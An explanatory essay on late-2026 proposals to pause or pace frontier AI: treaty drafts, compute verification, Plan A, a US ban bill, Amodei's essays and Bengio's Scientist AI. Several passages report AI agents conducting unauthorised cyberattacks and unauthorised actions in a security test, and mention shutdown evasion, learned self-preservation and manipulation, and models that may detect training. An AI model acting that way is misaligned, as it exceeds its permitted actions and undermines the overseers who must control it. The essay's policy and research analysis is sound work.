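A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to destroy or give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built bombs despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

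### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that chips are used as their owners declare, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

Monitoring is easiest to start at the factory, because a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from these factories to a declared data centre. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because China is building its own supply chain.

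Existing chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records would account for many of the rest, and large data centres are difficult to hide. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data centre.

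The drafters expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Finding every cluster above the limit of 16 chips would take about two years. They are confident about finding the largest sites, unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. Most of the world's AI chips, however, are in a fairly small number of large facilities.

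### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector can't tell by looking at a server rack whether it is running a model for customers (inference) or training a new one. Training involves much more communication between chips, so one option is to replace the fast connections between them with slow ones. Inference could continue, but conventional large-scale training would become very slow. Researchers are developing ways to train with less communication, so the draft would restrict that work.

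Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a more precise method, which owners could add to existing data centres:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data that passes between servers.
2. The devices send inspectors a "hash" of each record, a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. The owner keeps the record itself.
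3. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner must produce the matching records for checking on the site.
4. Isolated computers inside the facility repeat the recorded work and check that they get the same result.
5. The inspectors receive only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

Random checks can catch a secret training run even if they are infrequent, because a large run takes many steps. If a run needs 50,000 steps and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked, the chance that inspectors miss every step is (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or about 0.7 per cent. This assumes each check is reliable and every step leaves a record.

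A failed check would not prove cheating, since a faulty chip or a cosmic ray could also change a result. If inspectors treated every error as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every claim of a malfunction, a government could cheat with little fear of the consequences. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate errors, and presents the system as a working draft for other experts to criticise. The target is for it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has yet shown that the full system can achieve this.

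Other methods each cover part of the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that electricity use can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns a finer measurement, the current supplied to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another way to record a cluster's traffic, which would give inspectors raw evidence to analyse with other tools.

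Baker and colleagues say governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews soonest, but nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. They expect cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring features inside chips that could withstand covert attacks by a government. They saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

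If inspectors can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. A treaty that took effect now would therefore either need inspectors permanently inside data centres or shut down services that people use every day.

The task has also become harder since 2025. Scher and colleagues thought then that running existing models would do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that AI able to automate research would require more invasive controls. Models now do a growing share of AI research, and a ban on large training runs would not stop people from using them to look for better methods.

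### Plan A and the American bill

Plan A is meant to control when and how superintelligence arrives, not to prevent it. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would first take joint control of new chips, then trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and set huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

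The AI Futures Project limits the delay because it expects the deal to break down eventually. Alexander points out that New START expired and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. Companies would have to disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework", as Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios. Disclosure would help people judge whether a system was safe but would also spread methods that make training cheaper.

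Some readers of the announcement wanted a ban on sharing such methods. Kokotajlo's team replied that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the dangers. The team also described a stricter option, Plan S, and conceded that it might be better. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Kokotajlo's view of Plan A as "the least bad plan he's aware of", which is modest optimism.

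The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. It covers how governments would monitor data centres in much more detail than how they would settle disagreements. The MIRI draft has a procedure, but either superpower could block a decision, so it isn't clear that this solves the problem.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

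The second definition resembles the one in the MIRI draft, which refers to the destruction of humanity. The first is far broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence and might cover products already on sale. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes that complaint and reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. A ban on precursors lets a regulator act before superintelligence exists, but some warning signs have already appeared. The summary's examples of dangerous capabilities include evading shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents carried out such cyberattacks in July 2026.

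Under the bill, a company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Advanced AI development would pause until the agency had rules in place. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

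| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide, led by the United States and China | The United States and China, then other countries | The United States |
| What it stops | Large training runs and research into better methods | Progress beyond a ceiling that rises over time | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development for a time |
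| How it ends | When both powers agree that the danger has passed | With superintelligence in about 2040 | The pause ends when a regulator has rules, but the ban has no end date |

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 without releasing the full text. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear. The bill has not become law. Reason reported that in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

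### Would China join, and would it cheat?

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, but nobody can plan for that to happen. Alexander says China has another motive to agree, because it is behind in the race and would benefit from an agreement that enforced a tie. That motive weakens as the gap closes, although the United States would then be giving up less.

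The AI Futures Project designed its plan on the assumption that both sides would cheat as much as they could. It estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 per cent, the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That calculation depends heavily on *g*. If efficiency improved threefold every year, 1.5 per cent of China's chips could do as much after 3.8 years as all of them do today. That might not be enough to win, but a safe decade does seem to require much slower progress in algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

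Governments that feared superintelligence would have less reason to cheat, but a government that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted. The drafters therefore want verification that works without trust, though the technology for it isn't finished.

### "An exhaustive surveillance state"

At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks had once favoured narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Now, he said, "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of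 the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

This description of Hendrycks's proposal seems exaggerated, at least at first. The largest training runs take place in huge data centres owned by a few companies. Governments already keep inspectors in workplaces that worry them far less. The United States stations two in every commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without one present. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so inspectors would have no reason to visit ordinary homes.

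Hodak's objection becomes stronger with time. As training gets more efficient, smaller clusters become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers eventually would too if nothing slowed the trend. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research, which means watching several thousand people and telling them what they may not teach or publish. A long halt therefore involves some intrusive surveillance, and the choice is largely whether to monitor computers or researchers.

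Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because one company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is near. Baker and colleagues suggest practical safeguards, such as monitoring only the largest uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

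### Would a pause cause a sudden jump?

In 2023, AI Impacts looked for examples of an overhang, or build-up of unused potential, in other technologies and found no clear ones. American nuclear power lost skilled workers during its long stall instead of building up potential. Supersonic airliners have not made a sudden advance either, more than fifty years after the ban on flights over land.

The nuclear test moratorium is a better precedent for the worry, because the Soviet Union kept preparing for tests during it and then carried out many in quick succession. In AI, preparation would mean making chips and improving algorithms, and a pause that covered only large training runs would allow both.

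The MIRI draft restricts research and lets the council limit how many chips factories make each year. It leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using the AI they have, but this means a country that broke the agreement could quickly restart large training runs. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a country that cheated to spend ten years or more rebuilding, but decided that the extra safety did not clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Plan A raises its ceiling in steps, which is meant to avoid a jump.

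### Could a temporary ban become permanent?

Other prominent thinkers share Matthew Barnett's fear that a pause might never end. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI, has said that it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence. For people who expect advanced AI to cure diseases or prevent other disasters, a halt that lasted longer than necessary would be a great loss.

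The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with years of proven success and broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Members would review the agreement every three years, but lifting the restrictions would require consensus, so either superpower could keep them in force indefinitely. Dean Ball asked of the 2025 statement how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it, and the same question applies here.

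Past restrictions suggest that the danger of a pause lasting too long is greatest under domestic law. The American ban on supersonic flight over land has remained in place for more than twenty years since Concorde's retirement, because keeping it required no action. International limits need continued cooperation between rivals and can lapse without it, as New START did. The AI Futures Project worries much more that its deal would end too soon than that it would last too long. The American bill carries more of the risk that Barnett describes, because its pause would continue until a new agency was running and had written its rules, which could take years if the agency were hostile or underfunded.

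## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies made a milder request than those in the treaty drafts and the American bill, which outsiders had written. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures at first count. It warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

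The statement's signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but were not yet asking them to do so. Competition put any one of them that slowed down alone at too great a disadvantage. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. No leading laboratory had accepted the Future of Life Institute's request in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed this statement within hours, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

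Both companies also stopped some work that summer. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

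### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the recent acceleration from recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

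1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

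The steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but the second and third depend on the first, because companies that can't check on one another have little reason to keep a promise to slow down.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment on the employees' statement. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

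The replies to Amodei are some evidence for the Future of Life Institute's theory that the companies would welcome a pause if their rivals joined, since fierce competitors said within hours that they wanted to go more slowly. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and none of them had yet agreed to a limit.

### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He complained of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen, as Duster reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). His adviser David Sacks replied that companies were free to slow down on their own. Garekar explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump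 sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible.

Beijing objected too. Asked about the essay, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). In the essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China, but he also said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). From China's side, this looks like an invitation to slow down while staying behind. Amodei could answer that American companies can slow down only if they have a lead.

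Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's refusal reflects the state of relations between the two countries and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Chinese government had already shown some concern about the danger. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

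Trump hosted Xi Jinping later in September, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". A hotline could help in an emergency, and governments that have one may find it easier to negotiate later. But neither meeting limited how fast anyone develops AI.

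### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws. Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

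The accord may help with verification if the evaluators get real access, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed it for advocating steps like his first one. But it did nothing to slow development. At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). OpenAI launched new products the same day. Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", which could make it harder to draft a law against superintelligence. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

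### Antitrust law and the problem of agreeing

Sacks was right that any company may slow down alone, but American antitrust law makes it much riskier for several to do so together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to build less or later looks much like the agreements to restrict output that courts punish most severely.

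A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the rule and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

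The amount of legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to make developers stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
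- The law requires the tests and the pauses.

The first option involves no agreement between rivals, so it is the safest legally, but it leaves a careful company exposed to competition. The second and third address that competition but carry the most antitrust risk. The fourth avoids both problems but needs a legislature to act. Agreements on common safety tests probably carry less legal risk than agreements on speed, because courts have long tolerated industries that set technical standards.

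The government could remove much of the antitrust risk without a full regulatory law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, though private parties could still sue for three times their losses. Only Congress can grant a complete exemption. Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, mentions arguments that the president might instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. This risk may be why Anthropic called in early September for a coordination mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective".

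Besides the antitrust problem, Leicht says the companies must first agree on what a slower pace means. They could limit the capabilities of their models, the compute they use for research, or the share of their resources that goes into new systems instead of existing ones. In October Altman described three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, says psychology is also an obstacle, because each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going.

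### The November essay

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Pressure on the company had grown. More than 100 people had protested outside its San Francisco office the day trading began to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

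The new essay outlined a law with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed, initially 60 to 90 days.
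5. The government would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fourth principle is the newest. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to speed up calculations on their chips, and Amodei does not want to stop that. But an AI system might also build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involved. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should allow it. The waiting period is his attempt to set a limit between these two cases, and a regulator could lengthen it considerably.

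Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

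Anthropic adopted its own experimental waiting period of 14 days, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. The company also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

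He still rejected a halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In January he had ruled out even a substantial slowdown, so his judgement of what is feasible has changed quickly.

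### Pause first, or negotiate first?

The AI Futures Project responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group supported the first three principles and liked the idea of waiting periods, but disagreed with Amodei about the overall strategy. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal such as the group's Plan A. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

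The two sides disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he says little about international coordination in his second essay. The group thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. It thinks careful domestic regulation would use up that lead and leave the hardest problems unsolved.

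An American pause would answer Beijing's complaint that calls to slow down are a way of holding China back. It would also use up some of the American lead before China had promised anything. The Soviet Union prepared to resume testing during the nuclear test moratorium, which shows the risk of relying on a rival's restraint without inspections. Either way, the group needs the cooperation of a president who had just rejected a much smaller request. The AI Futures Project's earlier post *How to pace the US frontier* suggests beginning with domestic rules, whereas Plan A puts international coordination first.

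The group also dislikes the fifth principle and would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Inspectors can count compute, whereas applying a threshold requires judging how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable at present, but would rather have the government make them than the companies.

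### How much delay the measures would buy

The group used its forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would push back later developments. These are its median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

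In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two-week waiting period gains more time than the six-week training delay because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. The training delay happens only once, and during it Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the models they have, use the idle chips for experiments, and start the postponed run with better methods. If the six-week delay sets progress back by two to three days, research during those weeks loses only about 5 to 7 per cent of its normal progress.

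A simple calculation shows how a waiting period can cost more time than its own length. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the models that researchers may use, and that without a wait this capability grows continuously at a rate of *k* = 2 a year, doubling about every four months. If they may use only models at least *w* years old, growth settles at a rate *r*, where

*r* = *k* e^(−*rw*).

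Without a wait, a tenfold improvement takes about 14 months. With a 75-day wait, *r* falls to about 1.48 and the same improvement takes nearly 19 months, about five months longer. With a 14-day wait, *r* is about 1.86 and the improvement takes just under 15 months, about one month longer. The growth rate here is invented, but the same effect explains why the delays in the group's table are longer for the more distant milestone.

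The group's figures rest on generous assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day period, it assumed that the rule would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. For the 14-day estimate, the group assumed that the wait would stay in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but rivals that don't wait could overtake a company that does. The group stresses that its medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

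Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to judge how much the delay could hurt Anthropic commercially, but a poor way to judge how much later dangerous AI will arrive. This difference helps to explain why a company can feel it has made a real sacrifice while its critics see almost no change.

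### What would you do with the extra time?

Amodei says this was always the question about a pause, and that in 2023 it had no good answer because the models were too weak to study. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since asked Senator Sanders the same question. One possible answer is in Sanders's bill, which would pause advanced development while a new agency wrote its rules.

Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster and would give the public more time to decide how it wants AI used. The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research, so it would use that period to negotiate for more time.

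In one small example, Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had already reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The number of problems is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were, but the staff transfers matter because people who are securing a model are not making the next one more capable. In September, however, Adler thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent another incident and needed to use the extra time to build them.

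Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter is reasonable if the purpose of a pause is to experiment on AI models. But some of the work, such as developing the science of verification, did not require strong models. Singer called that science "nascent" in September 2026, and it would probably be further along if governments had begun serious work on it three years earlier. They could have done so without a pause, so they did not lack the time.

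### What had slowed by December 2026

By early December Anthropic had slowed down more visibly than its rivals. Besides the later training run and the 14-day wait, it had postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in the summer and had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Both companies made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them.

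AI research had not clearly slowed. In November METR, the non-profit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The leading companies had no binding common limit. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised a record $81 billion in its flotation. OpenAI had been seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, though Altman said it would postpone its own flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions".

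Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened on the day the delay was announced. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had other causes, and shareholders may have expected a six-week delay to make little difference. Still, the rise suggests that companies have some room to be more cautious before their owners object.

The next chance for a binding limit is in Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a law on AI. Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

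## Building a different kind of AI instead of stopping

When Amodei rejected a halt in November 2026, he also objected to the view that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In the essay that proposed his principles for legislation, he recalls people who saw it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do. If he is right, critics might do more good by helping to decide what kind of AI is built than by asking companies to build none.

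For example, he says that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. He adds that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts his conclusion more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless builders can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But Amodei's examples of choices changing the risk don't show that any available choice makes it small. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a builder's safest choice may be not to build one.

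One company's choices also apply only to its own models. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 23 per cent. It falls only to about 19 per cent if one company makes its models perfectly safe, but to about 12 per cent if all five halve their risk.

Amodei therefore needs other companies to copy Anthropic, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects some candidates praise a practice just to get the job. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

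### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Researchers could use a Scientist AI to develop hypotheses, or as a guardrail that checks what AI agents are about to do. They could also use it to help build superintelligence more safely, so adopting the design would not necessarily mean avoiding superintelligence forever.

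Today's chatbots learn first by imitating human writing and then from rewards for answers that people like. Bengio's team thinks that imitation can teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards for approval can teach them to flatter and manipulate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how they hope to avoid both:

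1. Software rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. If a newspaper wrote that a bridge is safe, the system learns that the newspaper said so on a certain date. Only such things as direct measurements and proofs count as facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given all this evidence. One possible explanation of the newspaper's claim is that the bridge really is safe, so the network has to estimate how likely that is too.
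3. For hard questions, another component, the Explainer, suggests statements that would help with the answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and people can read the resulting chain of reasoning.
4. The developers never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. It trains on a fixed set of data, so training gives it no reason to make its own predictions come true.
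5. Before releasing an answer or letting an agent act, ordinary software asks the Predictor how much this would raise the chance of harm, and refuses if the increase is too large.

The fifth step compares odds. If *p* is the chance of harm from acting and *p*₀ is the chance of harm from doing nothing, the software refuses when

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) > *α*.

An action that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 scores about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block it. The same threshold would allow an action that raised the chance from 10 to 40 per cent, because it scores only 1.8. Whoever sets *α* therefore has to consider how dangerous the situation already is.

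The team's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly generated ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The team expects *R* to be tiny because the catastrophes it has in mind would require a Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, and very few would do that by accident. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

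Those values are invented, and the theorem doesn't provide the real ones. If training multiplied the share by a billion, the limit would be useless. The team argues that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harm, and it has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is a plain-language summary from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system. It says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. It also gives only requirements, not a finished method, for the software that rewrites the training text, although the rest of the design depends on that software.

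LawZero has tested some related ideas on other developers' models. In one experiment it describes, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model to identify the sentence. The models, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, often answered with perfect accuracy. One disturbance imitated a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. The experiment didn't test whether Scientist AI works.

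LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Anthropic's flotation raised several hundred times that amount. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

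### Powerful tools

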